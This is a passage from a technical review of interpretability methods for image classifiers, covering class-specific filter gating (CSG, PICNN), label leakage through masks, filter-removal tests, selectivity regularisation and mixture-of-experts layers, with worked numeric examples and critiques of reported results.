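Ideally, each filter would belong to exactly one class, with a single 1 in its column and zeros elsewhere. Liang and colleagues relaxed this because similar classes often share features and because gradient descent cannot easily optimise binary gates. Their gates can take any value from 0 to 1, but the largest gate in each column must be 1, so the gates sum to at least the number of filters. If $g$ equals that number, the penalty pushes each filter towards a single class.

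Three filters from the cat photograph in the first section are enough for an example. The averages of their maps are 3 for ears, 1 for wheels and 2 for the grey background. Their weights are 2, 0 and 0.5 for "cat" and 0, 3 and 1 for "car". On the standard path, the cat score is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 and the car score is 0 + 3 + 2 = 5, which gives "cat" a probability of 88%. Suppose that the gates are now:

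| Class | Ears | Wheels | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gated path uses the row for "cat", so the cat score is 6 + 0 + 0.4 = 6.4 and the car score is 0 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. The gates add up to 3.4, which is over the limit of 3, so the penalty lowers the background filter's gate for "cat". Cross-entropy also lowers this gate, because the background filter favours "car". In the end, the ear filter is reserved for "cat", and the wheel and background filters are reserved for "car".

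After each update, the training procedure divides every column by its largest value and clips the results to between 0 and 1. For example, a background column of 0.3 and 0.9 becomes 0.33 and 1.

Training alternates between the two paths. The gated path blocks most channels, so its corrections are much weaker than the standard path's, and adding the two together would make it harder for the filters to specialise. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, one epoch in three used the gated path. For the six animal classes of PASCAL VOC, a set of labelled photographs, two epochs in three used it after the first ten epochs.

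The gates change the filters because both paths must classify the same images correctly. In the example, when the wheels filter responds to a cat like this one, it adds 3 to the car score on the standard path but nothing on the gated path. According to Liang and colleagues, a filter that the gates block for a class therefore learns to respond to that class as little as possible. During testing, the network runs only the standard path, without the gates.

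### Probabilities instead of gates

Guo and colleagues also train a standard and a gated path, but they run both for every image and add the losses, with double weight on the gated path. Their table $P$ contains probabilities. For an image of class $c$, the network opens the gate $z_k$ of filter $k$ with probability $P_{c,k}$ and closes it otherwise (Bernoulli sampling). The open filters form the class's cluster. Their maps, with zeros in place of the other filters' maps, go to the same classifier that the standard path uses.

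To train these binary gates, PICNN rewrites each of them as

$$z_k = P_{c,k} + \eta_k, \qquad \eta_k = \begin{cases} 1 - P_{c,k} & \text{if } P_{c,k} \ge \epsilon_k \\ -P_{c,k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The result is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 with probability $P_{c,k}$. Training treats $\eta_k$ as a constant, so any correction to the gate passes unchanged to the probability.

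For the three filters, the row for "cat" might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. If the random numbers are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.50, only the ears gate opens, and the scores are 6 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The gradient of the loss is about −0.015 for the ears gate and +0.0025 for the background gate. Training therefore slightly raises the probability that the ears filter belongs to the cat cluster and lowers the probability that the background filter does.

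Guo and colleagues call this reparameterisation new, but it has the same effect as the straight-through estimator described in the first section. Like that estimator, it is biased, because $\eta_k$ actually changes with the probability. This weakens their argument that Gumbel-Softmax, an established way to train discrete choices, should be rejected for its bias, though their experiments still favour Bernoulli sampling.

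PICNN is also distinctive in selecting the row of the table with a pseudo-label, which it draws from the probabilities that the standard path predicts. For the cat photograph, the pseudo-label is "cat" in 88% of draws and "car" in 12%. The researchers first used the true label, but the gated path's loss quickly fell to zero because the prediction depended indirectly on the answer. As the network improves, the pseudo-label agrees with the true label more often.

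If the pseudo-label for an image of a cat is wrongly drawn as "car", and the row for "car" opens the wheels and background gates, the scores are 1 for "cat" and 5 for "car", and the loss is about 4.0. The pseudo-label is reparameterised like the gates, so training on this loss also updates the standard path and raises its probability of "cat".

### Measuring class-specific filters

To measure how closely filters match classes, Liang and colleagues introduced the mutual information score (MIS):

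$$\text{MIS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_c\, I(a_k;\, \mathbf{1}_{y=c})$$

Here $K$ is the number of filters, $a_k$ is the average of filter $k$'s map, and $\mathbf{1}_{y=c}$ is 1 if the image belongs to class $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the most information each filter's output gives about any one class, averaged over all filters. Suppose half the images show cats and half show cars. A filter that responds only to cats removes all 0.69 nats (one bit) of uncertainty about the class. If the wheels filter responds only to cars and the background filter responds equally to both, the MIS is (0.69 + 0.69 + 0)/3 = 0.46.

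The highest possible MIS is the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to a given class, which depends on the number of classes. With ten equally common classes, it is 0.325. On CIFAR-10, CSG raised the MIS of a 20-layer residual network from 0.112 to 0.160, about half the maximum. PICNN raised ResNet-18's from 0.191 to 0.243. For ImageNet, the CSG paper lists 0.551 for the ordinary network and 0.626 for CSG. With 1,000 equally common classes the maximum is only about 0.008, so the researchers must have calculated these values differently, perhaps on a sample with more equal numbers of images inside and outside each class.

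A high score for cats can also mean that a filter responds to everything except cats, since such a filter is as informative about cats as one that responds only to cats.

Guo and colleagues add three accuracies, which apply the sufficiency and necessity tests to a class's cluster. For the cat photograph, with ears as the cat cluster, they would use these calculations:

| Accuracy | Filters the classifier receives | Cat score | Car score | Answer |
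|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC1 | All | 7 | 5 | cat |
| ACC2 | Only the class's cluster | 6 | 0 | cat |
| ACC3 | All except the cluster | 1 | 5 | car |

ACC2 should be high and ACC3 should be low. For comparison, the researchers randomly assigned the filters of ordinary networks to clusters and calculated the same figures.

### Accuracy

The CSG paper compares its networks with the same backbones after ordinary training:

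| Dataset and network | Ordinary | CSG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| PASCAL VOC (six animals), ResNet-152 | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 67.84% |

The gains amount to 23 of 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10 and about 12 of 1,700 on PASCAL VOC, so they could be due to chance. On ImageNet, accuracy falls by 1.92 points, or 960 of the 50,000 validation images, although the paper claims no sacrifice in accuracy. ResNet-18 has only 512 filters in its last layer for 1,000 classes, so at least 488 classes cannot have a filter to themselves. The paper's figure for the density of the table implies that the gates of an average ImageNet class add up to about 0.8, compared with 6.4 on CIFAR-10.

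When Guo and colleagues tested CSG with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network. Its MIS was also lower, 0.132 against 0.191, which contradicts the original paper's results. The original settings may not have suited the network Guo and colleagues used, which was larger and pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Liang and colleagues trained a small one from scratch. On the two other datasets, CSG's accuracy was within 0.7 points of the ordinary network's. The CIFAR-10 result therefore suggests that CSG is sensitive to its settings, but it is weak evidence that CSG generally lowers accuracy by 12 points.

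These are the results for PICNN with ResNet-18. STL-10 is a set of photographs with only 5,000 training images, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Dataset (classes) | Ordinary network | PICNN, all filters | PICNN, cluster only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC Part (6) | 78.2% | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| STL-10 (10) | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 75.5% | 72.4% | 70.7% |
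| TinyImageNet (200) | 61.9% | 55.5% | 51.4% |

With up to ten classes, PICNN is at least as accurate as the ordinary network. With all filters, it is less accurate by 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.4 on TinyImageNet. Across the paper's 24 comparisons with ordinary networks, including three larger convolutional networks and a transformer, PICNN is more accurate in 13, equal in one and less accurate in ten, with differences from −6.4 to +3.7 points. The tables give single values without standard deviations, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

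In both designs, the losses are largest on the datasets with the most classes. This could be because larger sets of classes share more features, which makes reserved filters more wasteful. Neither paper tests this explanation, but other researchers have directly studied how class selectivity affects performance by raising or lowering it during training.

In normal use, CSG and PICNN classify images with all their filters, as the ordinary network does, so the filters reserved for cars also contribute to the scores when the image shows a cat. The headline accuracy is measured this way, a problem that neither paper raises. The accuracy of the reserved pathway alone (ACC2) is 4.8 points lower than the ordinary network's on CIFAR-100 and 10.5 points lower on TinyImageNet. A user who wants predictions that depend only on a class's filters would have to accept those losses.

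In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) train class-specific filters whose outputs are nearly binary, then turn those outputs into logical rules for classifying images.

### When the mask reveals the class

ACC2 may also overstate what the reserved filters can do. The mask that selects a cluster depends on a class label, so the pattern of zeros can tell the classifier the answer. Suppose that three filters, A, B and C, output 1 for every image and therefore contain no information. The cat cluster is A, the car cluster is B and C, and the classifier gives A a weight of 5 for "cat" and B a weight of 5 for "car":

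| Filters the classifier receives | Cat score | Car score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 5 | undecided |
| Cat cluster | 5 | 0 | cat |
| Car cluster | 0 | 5 | car |

If the true label selects the cluster, the gated path is always right, which is why the loss fell to zero in the experiment with true labels. CSG selects its gates by the true label throughout training, so its gated path can take the same shortcut. This cannot inflate its reported accuracy, because testing doesn't use the gates.

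The pseudo-label that Guo and colleagues present as the solution stops the mask from revealing the correct class, but the mask still reveals the class to which the standard path assigns a high probability. The gated path can then score almost as well as the standard path by reproducing its predictions, even if the cluster's maps contain little information. This objection is an inference from the design, not a finding of the paper, but the results are consistent with it. ACC2 never exceeded ACC1, and on the three datasets with ten classes or fewer, it was within one point of ACC1 in 21 of 22 comparisons. The exception was the transformer, with a gap of 5.6 points. Clusters that were sufficient would produce the same pattern, so ACC2 cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

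The shared classifier limits the shortcut to some extent, because its weights must also work when all filters are present. The three uninformative filters in the example would fail in that case, so at least some filters must respond differently to different classes.

In research on selecting input features, Jethani and colleagues showed in 2021 that handwritten digits could be read from the position of one pixel. They also proved that if labels contain no noise and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector and a classifier trained together can encode every label by selecting a single feature. A penalty on the number of selected features makes this the preferred solution. PICNN had more filters than classes (128 and 10 on CIFAR-10), and the label selects its masks, so PICNN doesn't have to recognise the class to choose one.

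A mask can mislead even if the classifier never learns to read it. The cat photograph's probability of being a cat was 88% with all three filters but 99.8% with the ears filter alone, because the mask removed the evidence for "car". In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved that explanations selected for a predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital based on the full medical notes, but leaving out "denies" from "denies chest pain" could raise this estimate to 80%. They also proved that an explanation selected for the true label can predict the label better than the complete data.

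Several remedies exist, but the PICNN experiments use none of them. Jethani and colleagues train a separate classifier on randomly chosen features so that it cannot learn a connection between masks and classes. They then use it to judge the selected features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* sets the standard that the same masked values should lead to the same prediction whether the selector or a random process chose the mask.

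*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but replaces the hidden values with random draws from the same feature's normal range instead of zeros, so the classifier cannot simply detect zeros. It could in principle still detect unusual combinations of values, but the paper's experiments found no leakage, even with highly correlated features. The equivalent for PICNN would be to replace each closed filter's map with the same filter's map for another, randomly chosen image.

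A simpler test would keep the same cluster of filters switched on for every image. With only the cat filters on, the network should still be able to separate cats from everything else. Because the mask never changes, it cannot reveal an image's class. Bau and colleagues tested VGG-16 this way, keeping 20 filters for recognising ski resorts.

### Removing a class's filters

The removal experiments are better evidence for the reserved filters. Liang and colleagues took the CSG network trained on CIFAR-10 and removed every filter whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5, after which the network could no longer recognise planes. The ordinary network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters with the highest average output for planes. Removing the filters for two classes at once had a similar result. The same filters were missing for every image, so the removal could not reveal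 an image's class.

However, the comparison ranks filters by activity, so it may underestimate how much a class depends on particular filters in the ordinary network. Melander and colleagues found that removing fewer channels is enough to destroy recognition of a class in an ordinary ResNet-50 when the channels are ranked by contribution rather than activity.

For PICNN, this table shows the accuracy with all filters (ACC1) and after removing the cluster (ACC3):

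| Network | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | PASCAL VOC Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.5% → 18.8% | 64.5% → 20.5% | 82.1% → 43.2% |
| VGG-11 | 91.5% → 19.2% | 71.6% → 31.6% | 84.0% → 34.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.1% → 33.3% | 89.6% → 65.7% | 80.0% → 63.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.7% → 46.2% | 83.2% → 73.4% | 91.7% → 76.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 95.6% → 40.3% | 83.9% → 74.6% | 92.8% → 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% → 38.0% | 84.2% → 76.4% | 94.0% → 87.3% |

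On CIFAR-10, removing the cluster severely reduced accuracy in all six networks, whereas removing a random cluster from the ordinary networks reduced it by at most 1.1 points. With ResNet-18, removing the cluster also left accuracy low on CIFAR-100 (13.1%) and TinyImageNet (8.2%). The filters in the cluster are clearly important to PICNN in these cases.

On PASCAL VOC Part, EfficientNet-B0 still reaches 87.3% without the cluster, a loss of only 6.7 points, and 93.7% with the cluster alone. The reserved filters therefore seem sufficient but mostly unnecessary, because the other filters also contain enough information to recognise the animal. MobileNetV2 gives a similar result. DenseNet-121 does worse than its ordinary counterpart, which fell to 71.4% after losing a random cluster. Guo and colleagues suggest that its dense connections bring too many low-level features into the last layer.

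They don't explain the difference between the datasets, but it may be due to the amount of training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, ten times as many as STL-10, and all the networks started with filters from ordinary ImageNet training. With the same number of epochs, the networks trained on the small datasets received far fewer updates, so their filters may have stayed closer to the entangled ones they started with.

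The comparison with Gumbel-Softmax shows why a sufficiency test needs a necessity test alongside it. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method for choosing clusters | All filters | Cluster only | All except the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-Softmax | 95.0% | 94.6% | 91.0% |
| Bernoulli sampling | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% |

Both versions are almost equally accurate with the cluster alone. But in the Gumbel-Softmax version, removing the cluster lowers accuracy by only four points, so the filters are still thoroughly entangled. A cluster can therefore score about 95% on its own even when the filters are not meaningfully separated.

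Some of the damage that ACC3 measures could come from unfamiliar input, because PICNN's classifier is trained on complete sets of maps and on single clusters, but never on everything except one cluster. The 87.3% for EfficientNet-B0 shows that such input doesn't always cause much harm, but removing random sets of the same size from the PICNN networks themselves would be a better control.

### What the reserved filters detect

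A filter reserved for cats might respond to ears, fur or the sofas in cat photos, and its class label doesn't show which. Guo and colleagues used Grad-CAM heat maps to see where the filters respond for ResNet-18 on PASCAL VOC Part. Maps from a class's cluster of filters highlighted features such as a cat's body or a horse's head, while those from the remaining filters mostly highlighted areas such as meadows and roads. Yet the remaining filters identified the animal 63.9% of the time, so the background may often be enough to identify it, or the heat maps may miss some of what the filters detect.

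Liang and colleagues tested location more systematically on the six animal classes. For cats, the average overlap (intersection over union) between a single filter's active region and the animal was 0.47 in the CSG network and 0.38 in the ordinary one. Overlap was also higher in the CSG network for most of the other classes. This shows that the filters' active regions match the animal more closely, but not which part of the animal each filter responds to.

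In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each filter in a high layer to detect a single part of one class, such as a cat's head, without using labels for parts. For a filter whose map has $n \times n$ positions, they defined $n^2$ templates, each with its peak at a different position and lower values further away. One more template is negative everywhere and represents the absence of the part.

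An added loss encourages high mutual information between the maps and the templates. Each filter is assigned the class that activates it most. For images of that class, the filter's map should match the template centred on its strongest response, and for all other images it should match the negative template. If a filter responds to both the head and the legs of a cat, its map has two peaks and fits no template well, so training suppresses one of the peaks. In the forward pass, the network multiplies the map by the chosen template, which removes activity far from the strongest response.

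Zhang and colleagues tested the result by measuring how often a filter's active region overlapped its best-matching body part with an intersection over union above 0.2, five times the threshold in *Network Dissection*. For networks that each recognised one kind of animal, the average rate rose from 49.5% to 77.0% with VGG-16 and from 34.8% to 65.4% with AlexNet. The filters mostly detected heads, which is more informative than knowing only which filters respond to cats.

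Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points in all 12 comparisons where the networks only had to separate one class from everything else. It rose by 0.5 to 8.0 points in all eight where they distinguished six or thirty kinds of animal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training make later learning easier, but the modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which might account for some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested what the filters detect and where, but did not remove filters to check whether the predictions depend on them.

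*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) places CSG among methods that constrain filters to make them easier to understand. But a filter can be easy to understand without being much help in identifying an image's class. PICNN's comparison includes a successor to the part-based design that handles image regions of any shape and ignores classes. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 95.5%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's, but its MIS was only 0.067, about a third of the ordinary network's. Similarly, a wheel detector shared by cars, bicycles and motorcycles would have an obvious meaning to a person, but its output would do little to distinguish the three vehicles.

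## Experiments that raise or lower class selectivity

CSG and PICNN lost accuracy on the datasets with the most classes, but they also add gates and a second path, so those drops don't show how much class-specific filters alone reduce accuracy. A more direct test is to make the filters of an ordinary network more or less class-specific without changing its architecture. Leavitt and Morcos did this by adding a single term to the training loss in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). They published a longer version with larger networks in 2021.

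### The class selectivity index

The term depends on a number that describes how unevenly a filter responds to different classes. It comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who modelled it on measures that neuroscientists use for brain cells:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the filter's average output for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average output for all other classes. The index runs from 0, for a filter that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a filter that responds to only one.

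Suppose a filter for pointed ears has an average output of 3 for cats, 0.9 for dogs, and 0 for cars and trucks. The average for the other three classes is 0.3, so the index is (3 − 0.3)/(3 + 0.3) = 0.82. These invented filters cover the whole range:

| Filter | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Trucks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat whiskers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pointed ears | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
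| Fur | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Grey background | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.00 |

The fur filter separates animals from vehicles perfectly but scores only 0.50. The score also depends on the number of classes. With 200 classes, a filter that responded equally to two classes and to no others would score 0.99, and one that responded equally to 20 would score 0.83. A filter that responds to everything except cats scores 0.20 in the four-class example, although its mutual information score from the previous section would be as high as that of a filter that responds only to cats.

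### Removing selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing a selective unit harms a network more than removing an unselective one. They studied a non-convolutional network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They set the output of one unit at a time to zero and compared the increase in test loss with the unit's selectivity index.

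The rank correlation between a filter's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in the digit network, which is close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective filter tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In the later layers, where CSG and PICNN reserve their filters, selectivity and damage were unrelated. On ImageNet, removing highly selective filters also did no more harm than removing others.

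These results are weaker evidence against class-specific filters than they seem. The test loss covers all classes, but a filter that detects only cats mostly affects images of cats, a tenth of CIFAR-10, while an edge detector can affect every image. Filters can also be redundant, so removing one of two cat detectors may change little. Leavitt and Morcos raise the redundancy objection themselves. They cite a 2018 study in which Amjad, Liu and Geiger confirmed the result for single units but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively.

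*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reduces both problems by removing a group of neurons from a general-purpose audio model and measuring the effect on each class. Switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected the classification of musical genres, while switching off random neurons had no effect. In a second test, on emotional speech, removing the targeted neurons lowered accuracy for anger and happiness and changed the other classes only slightly. This evidence comes from sound and does not replicate the image experiments, but it agrees with the finding in the first section that removing one filter can hurt the classification of youth hostels far more than that of the average class.

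Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that depend more on individual units can perform worse on new images. They trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of filters better than the five that did worst. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, also withstood removal less well than networks trained on the true labels. A large drop in accuracy in a necessity test therefore shows that a network relies on a pathway, but not that this reliance improves accuracy.

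### A term in the loss

Removing units from a finished network cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

$\mu_{SI}$ is the index averaged over the filters in each layer and then over the layers. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalizes it. For example, with $\alpha = -1$, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13. In the main experiments, the term covered every hidden layer but not the output layer, which has to be class-selective in any classifier.

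The first version used ResNet-20 and a network similar to VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10. The 2021 version added ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each setting had 20 training runs, or five for ResNet-50, so chance is a much less likely explanation for small differences than in the PICNN tables. The two versions together give these results:

| $\alpha$ | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 |
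|---|---|---|
| −3 | No clear difference from ordinary training | Not tested |
| −2 | Higher than with ordinary training | About 0.5 points lower |
| −1 | 53.60% | Slightly lower |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 51.57% | Just over 90% |
| 0.7 | Lower | About 5 points lower |
| 2 | About 6 points below the result for −2 | About 60% |
| 5 | About 25% | About 30% |

### Lowering selectivity

With $\alpha = -1$, the mean class selectivity index of ResNet-18 fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose by two points. With $\alpha = -3$, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was not significantly different from that after ordinary training. ResNet-50's accuracy rose by more than one point at its best setting.

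Reducing class selectivity did not improve the accuracy of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they could lose most of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy. In ResNet-20, reducing the mean selectivity index by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by two percentage points. In the VGG network, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point.

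The accuracy gain on Tiny ImageNet is less certain than the finding that networks can largely do without selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a related measure, d′, which divides the difference between $\mu_{max}$ and $\mu_{-max}$ by the spread of the filter's outputs. Lowering d′ did not improve ResNet-18's accuracy, although raising it still reduced accuracy quickly. The gain may depend on how the penalty defines selectivity.

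A network can recognise classes without class-selective filters because a classifier can calculate weighted sums of filter outputs. Suppose one filter outputs 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, and another outputs 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. Each has a selectivity index of only 0.2, but three times the first output minus twice the second gives 5 for cats and 0 for dogs.

A network could satisfy the penalty by keeping its selectivity in combinations of filters rather than in individual filters. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis, which compares layers but ignores differences that a reversible recombination of filters could produce. At nearly every penalty strength, the penalized networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than recombine the filters. Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the most selective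 combinations they could find, and on average these too were less selective in the penalized networks.

### Raising selectivity

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all four networks. In ResNet-18 and the VGG network, the drop in accuracy was statistically significant even at $\alpha = 0.1$, the smallest value tested. Leavitt and Morcos describe trained networks as being at the edge of a performance cliff.

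The collapse in accuracy at $\alpha = 5$ is the least informative part of this evidence. With ten classes, guessing gives a cross-entropy only about 2.3 higher than that of a perfect classifier. At $\alpha = 5$, raising the mean index from 0.22 to 0.6 would lower the loss by 1.9, which can offset the increase in cross-entropy from a large drop in accuracy. The drops in accuracy at small values of $\alpha$ are more informative, because the reward for selectivity is then small compared with the cross-entropy.

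Leavitt and Morcos checked other explanations for the accuracy loss. Rewarding selectivity left many dead filters in ResNet-20, which might have reduced its capacity. When they replaced the rectifier with a version that lets a small negative signal through, no filters died, but most of the accuracy loss remained. A filter can also score 1 on selectivity by responding to only a handful of cat images. At $\alpha = 0.7$, however, most of ResNet-20's filters still responded to more than 80% of the images, and accuracy had already fallen by five points. Introducing the reward gradually over the first five epochs reduced the damage only slightly.

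### Do late layers behave differently?

The results of the main experiments may not apply to designs with class-specific filters, such as CSG and PICNN. The experiments pushed every hidden layer towards selectivity, whereas CSG and PICNN constrain one late layer and let classes share filters. Early filters detect edges and textures that almost all classes need, so forcing them to specialise could do damage that a constraint on the last layer would avoid.

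An appendix to the 2021 version tests part of this reply by applying the term only to the first three or the last three layers:

| Change | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower selectivity, first three layers | Accuracy rises | Little or no effect |
| Lower selectivity, last three layers | Gain of less than 0.5 points, gone by $\alpha = -0.4$ | Accuracy falls |
| Raise selectivity, first three layers | Immediate fall | Immediate fall |
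| Raise selectivity, last three layers | Immediate fall | Immediate fall |

The first two rows support the designers. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. The search for selective combinations is consistent with this. In the last two convolutional layers, the best combinations were about equally selective at every penalty strength, so the penalty seems to have spread class information over several filters there without removing it.

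The last row contradicts the designers, because increasing selectivity in the late layers still reduced accuracy. At high strengths, it may even have reduced accuracy more than in the early layers. For ResNet-18, the plotted accuracies for the first three layers fit on an axis that starts at 48.5%, while those for the last three need one that starts at 10%.

The point about sharing is also limited on Tiny ImageNet. A filter shared equally by 20 of the 200 classes can score 0.83, so a network's mean index could more than double from its usual 0.35 while its filters were still shared by small groups of classes. The point is stronger on CIFAR-10, where a filter shared by five of the ten classes can score at most 0.38.

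Yet CSG kept the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the selectivity regulariser lowered it by five points at $\alpha = 0.7$. CSG may have raised class specificity by less, but the two studies measured it differently, so their results can't be compared. The difference in accuracy may also arise because CSG's gated path has to classify images correctly, which favours specialisation that helps with the task. The regulariser's selectivity term rewards any filter with uneven class averages, whether or not its output is useful. The regulariser experiments therefore show that greater selectivity can reduce accuracy even in late layers, but not that every method of producing it reduces accuracy by the same amount.

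### Selective filters early in training

Leavitt and Morcos end by asking why networks learn class-selective filters if they don't need them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* addressed this question by penalizing selectivity at different points in training. It found that selective neurons had to be present early for training to succeed, but suppressing them later had little effect on the final accuracy. The researchers speculate that these neurons are simple shortcuts, which the network finds while its behaviour is still nearly linear.

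This finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, which penalized selectivity from the first epoch and still produced accurate networks. Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they introduced the penalty gradually, so timing made little difference in their networks. The strength of the penalty or the choice of network could explain the disagreement. Both studies still found that a finished network can classify well with much less selectivity than ordinary training produces.

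### Selectivity for classes and for features

The evidence suggests that sharing units between classes is better for accuracy. All four networks could be trained to have less class selectivity than they normally learned without losing accuracy, and all four lost accuracy when trained to have more. However, the regulariser experiments used only small images, not full-size ImageNet photographs.

The consequences for interpretability are much less clear, because the index measures how a filter's output varies between classes but not what the filter detects. Sharing the wheel detector from the previous section among classes would lower its index without making it harder to understand. A filter that detects meadows could have a high index for cows even though it detects nothing about the animal itself. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their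 results may not extend to it.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of selectivity differ. Leavitt and Morcos report that Ukita found in 2018 that removing filters strongly tuned to edge orientation harmed a convolutional network more than removing weakly tuned ones. A network trained with $\alpha = -1$ might therefore have fewer filters for cats but just as many clear detectors of fur and wheels. Applying Network Dissection to networks trained at different values of $\alpha$ would test this directly.

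## Mixture-of-experts layers in convolutional networks

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a gate that sends each input to a few of them. Pathways through the layer are therefore made up of experts, which are much larger than filters and far fewer in number. A gate that picks two of four experts has only six options, compared with 2⁵¹² for a gate that can open any combination of 512 filters. If each expert handled a recognisable kind of image, a few sentences could describe the whole layer.

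Mixtures of experts date from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues developed a sparse version in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). It runs only the highest-scoring experts, so a language model can have thousands of them with little extra computation. In *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022), Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues put such layers into convolutional networks, mainly to make the networks easier to interpret.

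### One gating step

The gate gives expert $i$ a score $h_i$, keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (the set $T$), and turns their scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs $E_i(x)$:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{h_j}}$$

In the main design of Pavlitska and colleagues, the gate averages each incoming channel and calculates the scores as weighted sums of the averages. Suppose that it scores four experts for the cat photograph and selects two, and that each expert outputs only two numbers, one for ears and one for wheels:

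| Expert | Score | Weight | Output (ears, wheels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0.27 | (1, 2) |
| C | 0 | 0 | not computed |
| D | −1 | 0 | not computed |

The layer passes on 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (1, 2), or about (3.2, 0.5).

The gate selects a subset of the experts and mixes their outputs using continuous weights, so gradient descent can train it without the substitute gradients that binary gates need. If giving expert A more weight would lower the error, training raises A's score. This works only when the gate selects at least two experts, because this formula gives a single expert a weight of 1 whatever its score.

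### Why experts collapse

Experts C and D learn nothing from this photograph, while A and B improve. The gate is then more likely to choose A and B again, so they improve further. Shazeer and colleagues observed that gates tend to end up giving large weights to the same few experts. Pavlitska and colleagues call an expert dead if its average weight on the test images is below 1%.

They compared two kinds of remedy, both based on an expert's importance, the sum of its weights over a batch of training images. For example, in a batch of 100 images, four experts might have importances of 60, 30, 10 and 0.

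Soft constraints add a penalty to the training loss. One penalty, the importance loss from Shazeer and colleagues, is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the experts' importance values to their mean. Here, that is (22.9/25)² = 0.84. The other is the KL divergence between the experts' shares of the weight and equal shares, which is 0.49 here. Both are zero when every expert has an importance of 25. In the image classification experiments, each penalty was multiplied by 0.5.

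Hard constraints instead switch off an overused expert for an entire batch. The relative-importance rule takes the difference between an expert's importance and the mean, divides it by the mean, and sums the results over batches. For the first expert, one batch gives (60 − 25)/25 = 1.4. When the total exceeds 0.5, the expert's weight is set to zero for the next batch. Its relative importance in that batch is −1, which lowers the total to 0.4, so the expert can return.

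The mean-importance rule switches off an expert if its average weight per image since training began exceeds the mean across experts by more than 0.3. With four experts, the mean is 0.25. If two experts each take half the weight, they are only 0.25 above the mean, so on this reading of the rule they are never switched off, although the other two receive nothing.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-100

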